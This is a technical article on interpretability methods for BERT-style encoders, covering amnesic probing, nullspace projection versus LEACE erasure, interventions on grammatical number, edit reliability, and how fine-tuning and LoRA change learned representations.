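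Pretraining mostly requires BERT to predict hidden words, not reproduce visible ones, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the test on masked words, where BERT's accuracy is about 57% before erasure. Erasing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy to 33.3%, compared with 54.6% after random removal. Erasing entity types lowered it from 57.7% to 48.4%, compared with 56.9% after random removal. Erasing phrase starts again had little effect, leaving accuracy at 56.9%, compared with 57.5% after random removal. For dependency labels, the procedure removed 820 directions, more than the space has dimensions, and accuracy was 4.7% after both erasure and random removal.

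Erasing part of speech lowered accuracy much more for conjunctions and determiners than for nouns. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on gaps that should contain a conjunction, from 82.3% to 16.6% for determiners such as "the", and from 42.9% to 34.3% for nouns. BERT often filled the gaps with words of the wrong kind, such as "rotate" for "and" or "final" for "a". There were 12,700 gaps for determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, and a tagger classed BERT's predictions as nouns or verbs in 200 of them before the erasure and 3,982 afterwards. This pattern is more specific evidence than a fall in average accuracy, because general damage to the vectors would not obviously produce it.

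### A correction: mean projection and LEACE

Erasing dependency labels removed 738 of the space's 768 directions, which leaves very little for any prediction to use. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer reran the experiments for dependency labels and both kinds of part of speech in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (June 2025). The procedure removed 779 directions for dependency labels and left a word accuracy of 8.7%, while removing 779 random directions left 4.7%. Since random removal did more damage, the test gave no evidence that BERT uses dependency labels. Fine part of speech failed in the same way, although it had passed in the original study. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to random factors, such as the probes' starting weights, which affect how many rounds the procedure needs.

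The control itself is probably part of the problem, because removing random directions can destroy more than the erasure it is supposed to match. 779 random directions almost certainly span all 768 dimensions of the space, so removing them gives the head the same vector for every word. The probes' directions overlap more. In the rerun on gaps, removing 738 of them reduced the number of independent dimensions in the data by only 425.

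Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then tried two gentler methods. Mean projection needs no trained probes. For each label i, it computes the direction

wᵢ = uᵢ − u_rest,

where uᵢ is the average vector of the words with that label and u_rest is the average of the others. It then removes all these directions in a single step, so dependency labels cost 41 directions instead of several hundred.

*LEACE* (2023) introduces least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) and proves the theorem behind it, that a constant prediction does as well as any linear classifier if and only if all classes have the same average vector. Equal averages are sufficient because, for a convex loss such as log loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least its loss on the class's average vector. If all the averages are equal, the classifier can therefore do no better than if it saw the same vector every time and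 so made a constant prediction.

Many edits make the averages equal, and LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by average squared distance. Its formula is

r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[x]),

where E[x] is the average vector. The matrix W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in all directions, P keeps only the part that correlates with the labels, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from the original vector.

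In the two-coordinate example, where a and b agree in 87.5% of texts, LEACE turns (a, b) into (a − 0.75b, 0). The average squared change is 1.56, compared with 1.72 for mean projection. LEACE still has to alter a, because otherwise a probe could guess the sentiment from the grammatical number. This change lowers the probability of "are" from 0.98 to 0.73 for a complaint about kettles. LEACE therefore reduces the side effects of erasure but cannot separate two properties that are correlated in the data.

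These are the results of the rerun, as percentages of words that BERT predicted correctly:

| What the edit removed | Visible words: dependency label | Visible words: fine part of speech | Visible words: coarse part of speech | Gaps: dependency label | Gaps: fine part of speech | Gaps: coarse part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.1 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 57.0 | 57.0 | 57.0 |
| Property, by nullspace projection | 8.7 | 14.6 | 73.0 | 17.0 | 13.9 | 33.3 |
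| As many random directions | 4.7 | 4.9 | 90.2 | 9.2 | 4.7 | 54.3 |
| Property, by mean projection | 79.5 | 65.4 | 86.9 | 44.6 | 34.2 | 48.6 |
| Property, by LEACE | 86.8 | 71.0 | 90.2 | 48.2 | 37.6 | 50.4 |
| As many random directions as LEACE | 93.7 | 94.0 | 94.0 | 56.5 | 56.6 | 56.7 |

With LEACE, erasing dependency labels lowers accuracy on visible words from 94.1% to only 86.8%, compared with 93.7% after random removal. Erasing any of the three properties still lowers accuracy more than random removal does, which supports the original conclusion that BERT uses them, but the effects are much smaller. For coarse part of speech on visible words, the loss is 4 points, down from 32 in the original study. The properties matter more for masked words. Erasing fine part of speech lowers BERT's accuracy by a third on masked words and by a quarter on visible ones, probably because a visible word's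 identity is usually enough to reproduce it.

The table comes from single runs, though Dobrzeniecka and colleagues report that repeated runs gave similar results. They could not repeat the tests on phrase boundaries because the data were unavailable, but those results are less vulnerable to the criticism. Removing too much exaggerates a property's importance, and erasing the phrase boundaries did almost no harm. Many researchers still use the older method. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues counted 125 papers since 2024 that cite nullspace projection and mention neither alternative.

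### Erasure in earlier layers

Editing the final layer tests only whether the head uses a property, because only the head follows that layer. Earlier layers may have used the property to build the vector that the head receives. When Elazar and colleagues erased information about phrase boundaries from one layer at a time, BERT's masked-word predictions suffered most in layers 5 to 7. The effect was small for phrase starts, but it suggests that the middle layers use information that the head no longer needs.

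*LEACE* used its method to remove coarse part of speech from each layer of the smaller BERT in turn, using visible words. This version had 18 labels, and LEACE removed 17 dimensions. Nullspace projection removed 360, and a probe could still predict part of speech better than the majority baseline. Nullspace projection did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE had only a mild effect before layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11, although linear probes find part of speech most easily in earlier layers. Removing a property therefore does not necessarily matter most in the layer where it is easiest to decode.

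Later layers can also restore what an edit has removed. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers were 6 to 13 points less accurate than normal. When the erasure was in the upper half of the network, they were 17 to 46 points less accurate. The later layers presumably recompute the part of speech from the word and its neighbours. A peak at layer 11 may therefore mean that the network uses part of speech there, or only that one remaining layer is too few to restore what was erased.

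Gaps showed the opposite pattern. After part of speech was erased from the second layer, probes on all later layers reached only 33% to 42% accuracy. Erasure reduced the quality of the predictions most around layer 3 and at layer 12. A gap contains no word from which later layers could recover the property. Most probing studies use visible words, so their results are a poor guide to how BERT fills gaps.

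One way to prevent repairs is to erase the property from every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. Scrubbing starts at the bottom layer and fits each erasure to vectors already changed by the erasures below, since an erasure fitted to the unedited network might no longer work. The experiments used text generators. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, scrubbing part of speech raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions from every layer did not change it. Predicting tokens from their frequencies alone would give 2.90. An older linear erasure method, which does not adjust for correlations between dimensions, raised the loss to 3.24, so it would have made part of speech look far more important.

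### Grammatical number in BERT

Part of speech affects almost every prediction, so a general fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) uses a task that requires one specific property. In "The boy that holds the keys [MASK] to the movies", BERT should give "goes" a higher probability than "go" because the subject, "boy", is singular. The plural "keys" is a distractor. BERT usually succeeds, so it must use number somewhere, but which encoding of number it uses remains an open question.

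Linear probes could recover nearly all the information about grammatical number from visible nouns and verbs in every layer. When the verb was masked, the usable information at its position was zero in the input embeddings and close to its maximum by the middle layers. Lasri and colleagues then used nullspace projection to erase number at either the subject noun or the masked position. Erasing it at the noun hurt the predictions up to layer 8, while erasing it at the masked position hurt them only after layer 9. BERT therefore seems to move the information from the noun to the masked position before layer 9, although Lasri and colleagues say they cannot identify the exact layers.

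They also learned the directions from one kind of word and erased them from another. Erasing the noun directions at the gap had almost no effect, and neither did erasing the verb directions at the noun, so BERT uses separate encodings for the two. A single probe trained on nouns and verbs was almost perfect on both, but erasing its directions hurt the predictions at the noun and made little difference at the gap. So even a near-perfect probe can miss the encoding that the prediction uses. These cross-tests also address some of the criticism of nullspace projection, since general damage would have appeared whichever word the directions came from.

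Lasri and colleagues blocked attention to trace how information from the noun reaches the gap. Accuracy fell by only about 10% when they stopped the gap from attending to the noun in layers 6 to 10. It fell by up to about 40% when they stopped all tokens from attending to the noun, with the largest drop when they blocked layers 2 to 8. Most of the information apparently reaches the gap through other words.

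The representations of those other words also contain the subject's number. *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information* (Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček, 2023) tested whether BERT uses these copies, with 6,000 sentences like "This short boy definitely admires the firefighter". In BERT's later layers, linear probes could tell from the representation of any word, including "firefighter", whether the subject was singular or plural.

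Instead of erasing number, Hanna and colleagues reversed it. One method reflects a vector z across the probe's decision boundary:

z′ = z − 2 ((wᵀz + b) / ‖w‖²) w,

where w and b are the probe's weights and bias. If the probe's answer was "singular" for z, it is "plural" for z′. The other method uses no probe. It replaces the whole vector for a word with the vector for the same word in the matching sentence about "these short boys". They then hid the verb and measured how much probability BERT gave to verbs of the wrong number, which is close to zero without an intervention.

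Swapping the vector for "short", "the" or "firefighter" had no effect in any layer. Swapping the vector for the subject in early layers, or for the gap in late layers, had a large effect. So did swapping the vector for "this", which agrees with the subject in number. Swapping the vector for "definitely" had a slight effect, about 0.05, in layers 9 and 10. RoBERTa and smaller versions of both models gave similar results. The copies that affected the prediction could not be distinguished from those that did not by measuring usable information or codelength.

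The result for "firefighter" is unusually strong evidence that the prediction does not use the number information in that word's vector, because a swap replaces everything in the vector that depends on the subject's number, including any traces that a linear probe would miss. However, Hanna and colleagues changed only one word in one layer at a time, so if BERT could draw on several redundant copies of that information, changing one might have no effect.

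Reflecting the subject's vector also had almost no effect, although swapping it did have an effect. The probe may have found a different encoding from the one BERT uses, or reflection may work poorly on nouns that BERT splits into several tokens. If Hanna and colleagues had relied on the probe alone, they might have concluded that BERT ignores the subject's number.

### The reliability of the edits

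The reflected subject shows that an edit can fail without any sign in the output. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) proposed testing the edits separately, with probes trained on other data. Completeness measures whether an edit changed the property as intended. Selectivity measures how little it changed another property, and reliability is the harmonic mean of the two.

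If an edit is meant to remove a property with k values, a perfect result is a probe that gives each value a probability of 1/k, so

completeness = 1 − (k / (k − 1)) × δ,

where δ is the distance between the probe's probabilities and that even split. If the edit is meant to replace singular with plural, the probe should be certain of "plural", and completeness is simply 1 − δ.

Canby and colleagues edited the subject's number in BERT's vectors for hidden verbs. To measure selectivity, they checked whether the edit also changed what the vector contains about the number of a distracting noun, such as "keys". These are the scores for the final layer:

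| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE, which searches for a small subspace to remove | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep, which moves vectors across the probes' boundaries | Reversal | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM, which follows the gradient of an MLP probe | Reversal | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

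AlterRep used the same probes as nullspace projection, so the difference comes from how it used them. In layers 1 to 9, methods based on the gradients of an MLP probe were the most reliable, which suggests that linear edits are cruder there. No method was reliable in every layer. Canby and colleagues did not test LEACE.

The low completeness of removal partly reflects how Canby and colleagues define completeness. A score of 0.33 means that the testing probe still gave an average probability of about 0.83 to the value it predicted. If those predictions were wrong half the time, the probe would be no more accurate than guessing, and the property would count as erased under the definition used in amnesic probing. The testing probes were also never trained on a vector without number, because every English subject is either singular or plural. Canby and colleagues suspect that this explains the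 low scores and regard it as an inherent problem with removal. Retraining a probe on the edited vectors would test more directly whether number is still decodable.

*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, avoids the problem by applying LEACE only to a dataset about diagnosing diseases, where a patient may not have a symptom. The paper describes erasure as ill-defined for concepts such as gender and occupation, which change from one value to another. By this standard, reversing number makes more sense than removing it.

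### Work from 2026 on decodable but unused information

Nobody knows exactly which properties a good prediction requires in ordinary text. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, avoided this uncertainty by training small two-layer networks on sequences of nested brackets, such as "([{}])". To predict a closing bracket, a network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. Two other properties describe the nesting. Depth is the number of brackets currently open, and distance is the number of links between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms.

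Linear probes on the last layer predicted depth with a correlation of 0.67 and distance with 0.35. Removing the direction for depth had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Removing the two dimensions most relevant to distance also had no effect, while removing two random dimensions lowered accuracy by 20 points. But when Sharma and colleagues stopped the network from attending to the matching bracket, accuracy on brackets at least 10 positions apart fell by 97 points. Blocking attention to a random bracket lowered accuracy by 1 point.

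These results support a narrower conclusion than "decodable but unused". Distance was barely decodable, since the probe's squared error was larger than that of always guessing the average. The final prediction does not need depth and distance in the last layer's output, but the attention that finds the matching bracket depends on related directions. When Sharma and colleagues removed these from the vectors that determine the attention weights, attention to the matching bracket fell by between 0.78 and 0.89, from nearly 1. The networks also differ from a masked language model because they predict the next bracket from earlier ones.

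Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar result in Gemma-2-9B, a text generator, using a probe for whether a statement is true. They split the probe's direction into sparse features and removed some of them while the model answered "true" or "false". Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026), in *What do your logits know?*, studied vision-language models. They could decode almost everything about an image from the internal vectors, but the scores for "yes" and "no" contained mainly information that affects the answer.

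### Nonlinear traces and other predictors

LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can detect the erased property, but the masked-word prediction may still depend on it in a nonlinear form. In the earlier XOR example, the label is 1 if exactly one of two coordinates is 1. Both classes have the same average vector, (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE changes nothing, and an MLP can still predict the label perfectly.

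Even a linear masked-word head can use such a label. Suppose its vocabulary has four words, one for each combination of the two coordinates. The head can give the highest score to the word for the right combination, and that word determines the label. If erasing a property has no effect, the head may still be using a trace that linear probes can't detect. *LEACE* reports that earlier attempts at nonlinear erasure failed to block types of classifier other than the one they targeted. It conjectures that no practical method can block them all without damaging the rest of the vector, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

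Erasure also tests only the predictor that receives the edited vectors. *LEACE* gives an example with a classifier that predicts people's professions from BERT's [CLS] vectors for their biographies. Within a profession, the share of people classified correctly differed between women and men by an average of 0.198. Erasing gender from the vectors cut the difference to 0.084. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the difference rose to 0.158, even though logistic regression could no longer detect gender in them.

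## How fine-tuning changes the representations

In its profession example, *LEACE* retrained only the output layer, so the classifier kept receiving the same edited vectors. Developers usually fine-tune the encoder as well, so the finished classifier receives different vectors from the ones probed in the pretrained encoder.

The change starts at the task head. Let c be a text's [CLS] vector, W the head's weights, p the class probabilities that the head computes, and y a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The change to c that would lower the loss fastest is in the direction

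−∂L/∂c = Wᵀ(y − p).

With two classes and the first one correct, this equals (1 − p₁)(w₁ − w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the head's two rows. Training therefore pushes c along the direction the head currently uses to tell the classes apart, and pushes harder the lower the probability p₁ that the head gives the correct class. Training can move c only by adjusting the encoder's weights, and because every text passes through the same weights, the vectors of other texts move too.

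If the developer freezes the encoder, only W changes. Anything a probe found in the pretrained vectors is still available to the classifier, although W may not use it.

### Which layers change

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned the smaller BERT separately on MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (finding the answer to a question in a passage) and dependency parsing. They compared each layer's representations before and after fine-tuning using representational similarity analysis (RSA), with 5,000 tokens and cosine similarity. They repeated the experiments starting from three separate pretraining runs.

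Fine-tuning hardly changed the layers nearest the input. After training on MNLI, even the second-to-last layer had a similarity of 0.84 to the original. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged sharply. Training on parsing changed the network from layer 4 or 5 upwards, even though probes find much syntax in the pretrained vectors.

A few dimensions can dominate cosine similarity in BERT, so a second test is needed to check these figures. Merchant and colleagues froze the lower layers during fine-tuning to find out how many layers had to change. MNLI accuracy held up as long as the last two layers could change. SQuAD scores fell clearly when three or fewer layers could change, and parsing scores fell with even fewer layers frozen. Because the two tests agree, the RSA result is unlikely to come from a few dominant dimensions.

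These similarities come from Wikipedia sentences. Fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD changed the vectors considerably more for text from that same dataset. A comparison on general text will therefore understate how much the vectors have changed for the texts the classifier was built for.

Merchant and colleagues also trained new edge probes on each fine-tuned model. The table shows F1 scores for pretrained BERT and the change in points for the other models:

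| Probing task | Pretrained BERT | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 | −13.6 |
| Type of phrase | 84.4 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 | −12.9 |
| Grammatical relation | 95.5 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 | −18.2 |
| Semantic role | 92.9 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 | −15.0 |
| Whether two phrases refer to the same thing | 95.7 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −6.2 |
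| Relation between two nouns | 79.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 | −40.5 |

"What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?" concludes that fine-tuning does not make BERT forget its linguistic information, and the comparison with random weights supports this conclusion. The paper also describes the changes as comparable to the variation between fine-tuning runs, about 0.7 points, but some were larger. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, the error on grammatical relations rose from about 4.5% to 7%, an increase of more than half. Structural probes gave similar results. They recovered syntax trees slightly less well from the last layer of the MNLI and SQuAD models, and better from layer 5 upwards in the parsing model.

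### Label clusters move apart

A probe's score doesn't show how fine-tuning moved the vectors. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) applied their clustering method DirectProbe to five sizes of BERT, from 4.4 to 110 million parameters, before and after fine-tuning on five tasks. They also trained new two-layer probes on each version.

Where the representations of different labels overlapped, fine-tuning reduced the number of clusters. In the smallest BERT, the 17 parts of speech formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. Probe accuracy rose only from 90.8% to 91.7%, so the number of clusters is a poor measure of how much a classifier gains.

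Before fine-tuning, a linear boundary could separate any two labels in four of the five tasks in the 110-million-parameter BERT. Fine-tuning still moved the clusters apart, in different directions and by different distances. For the semantic role of prepositions, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 81.1%, and each label had one cluster both before and after. Zhou and Srikumar find the movement surprising because the labels were already separable. The clusters may move because the gradient above reaches zero only when the correct class has a probability of exactly 1, so training keeps widening the gaps after every example is on the correct side.

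The effect on other tasks depends on whether they need the same distinctions. Zhou and Srikumar fine-tuned BERT on one task and then tested how well a new probe could identify the function of prepositions, which has 40 labels:

| Fine-tuned on | Labels that moved further from their nearest neighbour | Average change in that distance | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 87.8% |
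| Preposition function | 40 | +5.29 | 89.6% |
| Preposition role | 27 | +1.02 | 88.5% |
| Part of speech | 0 | −1.68 | 83.2% |

Part-of-speech tagging gives all prepositions the same label, so training draws their representations together. Most of the information remains decodable despite the loss of 4.5 points. Raw distances also depend on the scale of the vectors. The learning rate in these experiments was ten times the one Merchant and colleagues used for parsing, so ordinary fine-tuning may move the clusters less.

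Even in the upper layers, the clusters kept much of their original layout. The distances between clusters before and after fine-tuning had a correlation above 0.5, so labels that were far apart in the pretrained encoder tended to stay relatively far apart.

Fine-tuning failed to improve accuracy in one of the 25 combinations of model and task. With a 29-million-parameter BERT, accuracy on preposition function fell from 86.3% to 85.1%, a difference of about five of the 457 test examples. This model also had the greatest mismatch between training and test data after fine-tuning, as the correlation between the cluster distances in the two sets fell from 0.82 to 0.44. Zhou and Srikumar suspect that the mismatch caused the failure but consider one case too little evidence to draw a conclusion. For preposition role in the largest model, the correlation fell almost as far, from 0.82 to 0.52, but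 accuracy rose by nearly seven points.

### Why a changed probe score can mislead

A probe may score higher after fine-tuning because the encoder learned something about the property, or because information it already had moved into the vector the probe takes as input. *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues, 2020) tried to distinguish these explanations in BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT by training linear probes on two summaries of each sentence, the [CLS] vector and the average of all token vectors.

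One probing task was to detect whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. The table gives the average change in accuracy over layers 7 to 12, in points, after fine-tuning on CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) or on the film-review sentences of SST:

| Encoder | CoLA, [CLS] | CoLA, average | SST, [CLS] | SST, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.7 | +1.5 | −4.6 | −3.2 |
| RoBERTa | +5.4 | +1.7 | −7.2 | −4.9 |
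| ALBERT | +3.4 | +0.7 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

After fine-tuning on CoLA, the encoders' [CLS] vectors improved much more on word order than their averaged token vectors did, but they still did not significantly beat the pretrained encoder's average. Most of the gain therefore seems to be information that the tokens already held, and probing only [CLS] could overstate how much the encoders learned about word order. After fine-tuning on RTE, another test of whether one sentence follows from another, RoBERTa's [CLS] vector became 3.3 points better for detecting swapped clauses, while the average became 0.5 points worse.

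Attention patterns support this reading. When Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on CoLA with a classifier on the [CLS] token, that token's attention spread over many more words in the last three layers. Attention changed little when the classifier used the average of the token representations instead. Pretraining had not required RoBERTa's [CLS] token to collect information about the whole sentence.

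Falling scores are harder to interpret. Linear probes did worse with both summaries after the encoder was fine-tuned on film reviews. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether the information was lost or only became nonlinearly encoded. MLP probes on the same vectors could help settle this.

The original masked-word head, when attached to the fine-tuned encoders, predicted hidden words less and less well as fine-tuning went on, and its predictions worsened more with film reviews than with CoLA. Restoring the pretrained versions of the last layers undid most of the decline, which again locates the change near the output. The fine-tuned encoders may still contain what is needed to predict words, because the head had been fitted to the old vectors and could not adjust to the new ones. The comparison between the two tasks is also uneven, because the encoders saw 67,000 film-review examples once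 and 8,600 CoLA examples three times, which amounts to well over twice as much training on the reviews.

### A random head and distorted features

A new task head starts with random weights, so at first the push on c, Wᵀ(y − p), has an arbitrary direction. It is also large, because the head is often wrong. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed how this can damage a good encoder. They analysed a linear encoder B with a linear head v, which predicts vᵀBx and minimises squared error. For one training example (x, y), the gradient is

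∇_B L = −2 (y − vᵀBx) v xᵀ.

The weight update from a training input x gives zero when multiplied by any direction u at right angles to x. Fine-tuning therefore changes the encoder's output for inputs like the training data but not in directions that the training data never cover, and the same head has to work with both the changed and unchanged outputs.

A small example shows how fine-tuning can do harm. Suppose the correct output is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and the pretrained encoder computes x₁ + x₂, so the head only has to multiply by 2. All the training inputs have x₂ = 0. If the encoder is frozen, the head learns the factor 2 and the output is correct for every input. If the head instead starts at zero and both parts train together in very small steps, the encoder ends up computing 1.6x₁ + x₂ and the head multiplies by 1.25. The resulting output, 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, is correct on the training data but wrong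 whenever x₂ is not zero.

The remedy is to train the head alone first and then fine-tune everything. In the example, the head reaches 2 and the error is zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change the encoder. In real networks some error remains, but the updates to the encoder are smaller and no longer random.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on image models, with six training sets and ten test sets that differed from the training images. One model learned from sketches, for example, and then had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. These are average accuracies:

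| Method | Images like the training data | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Training only the head | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Training the head first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Stopping the fine-tuning early did not close the gap. Even when the researchers used the different images to choose the stopping point, fine-tuning reached 61.3%, against 67.1% for training the head alone. On a set of animal photos, training the head first made the vectors move nearly 20 times less.

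The theory fits real networks only loosely. On those photos, ordinary fine-tuning moved the vectors of images resembling the training data only 13% further than the vectors of different images, whereas the linear model predicts no movement in directions the training data doesn't cover. The advantage of a frozen encoder depends on good pretrained features and a large difference between training and test data. With a weaker encoder, fine-tuning did better on the different animals too (71%, against 66% with the encoder frozen).

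*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) extends the analysis to transformers and tests it on several language datasets. It adds a second reason why training the head first protects the encoder. Training the head alone makes its weights much larger, and with a larger W, a smaller movement of c produces the same change in the class scores. The larger weights also make the classifier's probabilities less accurate, but rescaling the scores can correct this. The paper's approximation treats fine-tuning as a small step from the starting weights, so it explains the start of training better than a long run.

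### Newer encoders and low-rank adapters

Many developers now fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes each chosen weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction:

W = W₀ + BA.

For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, B and A together contain 12,288 numbers, about 2% of the 589,824 in W₀. The low rank limits the directions of the correction but not its size, so only experiments can show whether the vectors change less.

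The broadest recent comparison comes from protein models. Zeisler, Clancy and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Quantized and Efficiently Adapted Protein Language Models*, fine-tuned ESM-2, ESMC, ProtBERT and others on six tasks. They used both full fine-tuning and QLoRA, which adds LoRA to an encoder whose weights have been rounded to 4 bits. To compare layers, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA),

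CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where X and Y hold the two versions' vectors for the same tokens, with the averages subtracted. A value of 1 means that the vectors have the same arrangement.

Early layers again stayed close to the pretrained ones in nearly all models, and the middle and later layers changed more. QLoRA generally changed the vectors less than full fine-tuning did. Model size did not predict where the two methods diverged. In the 650-million-parameter version of ESM-2, they differed most in the middle and later layers, while in the 3-billion-parameter version they stayed aligned through the middle layers. In ESMC they diverged earlier. The layers that are stable in one encoder therefore can't be assumed to be stable in another, even within the same family.

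Zeisler and colleagues also predicted each protein's label from its ten nearest neighbours in every layer. Later layers usually gave better predictions, even before fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly strengthens an organisation that pretraining created. QLoRA strengthened it less, though many QLoRA models kept over 90% of the full models' performance.

Results from other models mostly agree. *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols* (2026) found that full fine-tuning changed layers 9 to 11 much more than LoRA did, while the first layer stayed similar under both. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) found that the later layers of four large language models changed most on every task. *Layer-wise LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) matched the performance of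 tuning all layers by tuning only a few, which is consistent with Merchant and colleagues' freezing experiments.

Fine-tuned encoders can have similar accuracy but different vectors. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), an encoder that classifies whether prompts are safe reached 84.5% accuracy with LoRA and 84.1% with full fine-tuning, averaged over 15 runs each. However, the layer comparisons suggest that a probe of the pretrained encoder describes the LoRA version better than the fully fine-tuned one.

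*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (Nadipalli, 2025) reports cosine similarities between pretrained and fine-tuned BERT that are near 1 in the first layers and drop sharply after layer 10. This is weak confirmation, because the comparison averages the vectors of a whole dataset into one, which hides changes to the vectors of individual texts. Nadipalli's sparse autoencoders suggest that even layer 3 began to respond to film words such as "plot" and "director". However, the autoencoders for the two models were trained separately, and Nadipalli examined only three features in each, so the difference may come from the autoencoders.

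Newer data also support the advice about summary vectors. In *Exploring the limits of pre-trained embeddings in machine-guided protein design*, Rodrigues, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether variants of a virus shell would form working particles. The variants differ only within a stretch of 28 amino acids out of 735. Before fine-tuning, an MLP was 87.1% accurate on ProtBERT's [CLS] vector and 89.7% accurate on the average of the amino acid vectors. After fine-tuning, whole-sequence vectors gave the best results, so a developer who had rejected [CLS] for its pretrained score would have chosen the wrong vector for the fine-tuned model.

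### How much of a description carries over

If a grammatical property can be decoded from the pretrained encoder, a new probe trained after fine-tuning can usually decode it too. This is most likely to hold for the lower layers and for averaged token vectors. A finding that a property is missing is less likely to hold, because fine-tuning can add the property or make it easier to extract.

Fine-tuning may move a property away from the direction where a probe found it. Suppose a pretrained vector holds grammatical number in its first coordinate and sentiment in its second, and fine-tuning swaps the two. Every distance between vectors stays the same, so RSA, CKA and the distances between clusters don't change. A newly trained probe for number works as well as the old one did, but the old probe now measures sentiment. Real fine-tuning is unlikely to cause such an exact swap, but none of these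 measures could rule it out.

Running the old probe on the new vectors, without retraining it, tests this directly. *Represented but misread* (2026) trained authorship probes on text generators, then ran them on the same models after the training that turns them into assistants. It measured the loss in d′, the distance between two classes' average scores in standard deviations. At the positions of the text, the average loss was at most 0.15 at every depth, although one model's loss reached 0.54 in its top layers. From the middle of the network onwards, the differences in the models' answers came from the positions after the text, where the models compute their answers.

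An encoder's nearest equivalent to those positions is [CLS], and Mosbach and colleagues' results suggest that fine-tuning likewise changes this summary vector more than the word vectors. The generators' small losses may not apply to a fine-tuned BERT, which has a new head and a different kind of training. A developer can check by running the old probe and a newly trained one on the fine-tuned encoder, using texts from the task. If only the new probe succeeds, the property is still decodable, but erasing the old direction would no longer test whether the classifier uses that property.

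## Which features a classifier trained later will use

Often several decodable properties predict a classifier's training labels, and the most reliable one is not always the one that training picks up first.

Suppose a frozen encoder gives every text two numbers. Feature A is 5 or −5, and its sign matches the label (positive or negative) for 90% of texts. Feature B is 0.1 or −0.1, and its sign always matches. A linear probe can read the sign of either feature perfectly. A developer now trains a logistic regression on both, starting with weights of zero. At first it gives every text a probability of 0.5, so it is off by 0.5 each time, and the sizes of the first gradients are

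A: 0.5 × 5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 2.0,

B: 0.5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.05.

The first step changes A's weight 40 times as much as B's. Each weight multiplies its own feature, so A then contributes 2,000 times as much to the score. With a learning rate of 0.1, the classifier's predictions match A after one step, which makes them right on 90% of the training texts. B needs about 10,000 more steps to outweigh A on the other 10%. If training continues to convergence with no penalty on large weights, the finished classifier relies on B. A's contribution to the score settles at about 1.1, while B's keeps growing because only B can lower the loss on every text.

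Fine-tuning usually stops after a few passes through the data, long before that point. A penalty on large weights also favours A. To add 1 to the score, A needs a weight of 0.2 and B a weight of 10, so a penalty on squared weights is 2,500 times as large for B. If the developer standardises the features first, the gradients become 0.4 for A and 0.5 for B, and the classifier relies more on B from the start.

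Fine-tuning the encoder as well could enlarge B, but the gradient that would do so is scaled by B's weight, which is close to zero early in training.

### Extractability and counterexamples

Real classifiers behave similarly. BERT fine-tuned on MNLI tends to predict that "the lawyer followed the judge" entails "the judge followed the lawyer", because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90% of pairs with this kind of overlap are labeled "entailment". Yet edge probes can recover semantic roles from BERT's vectors, so the encoder has the information needed to tell who followed whom.

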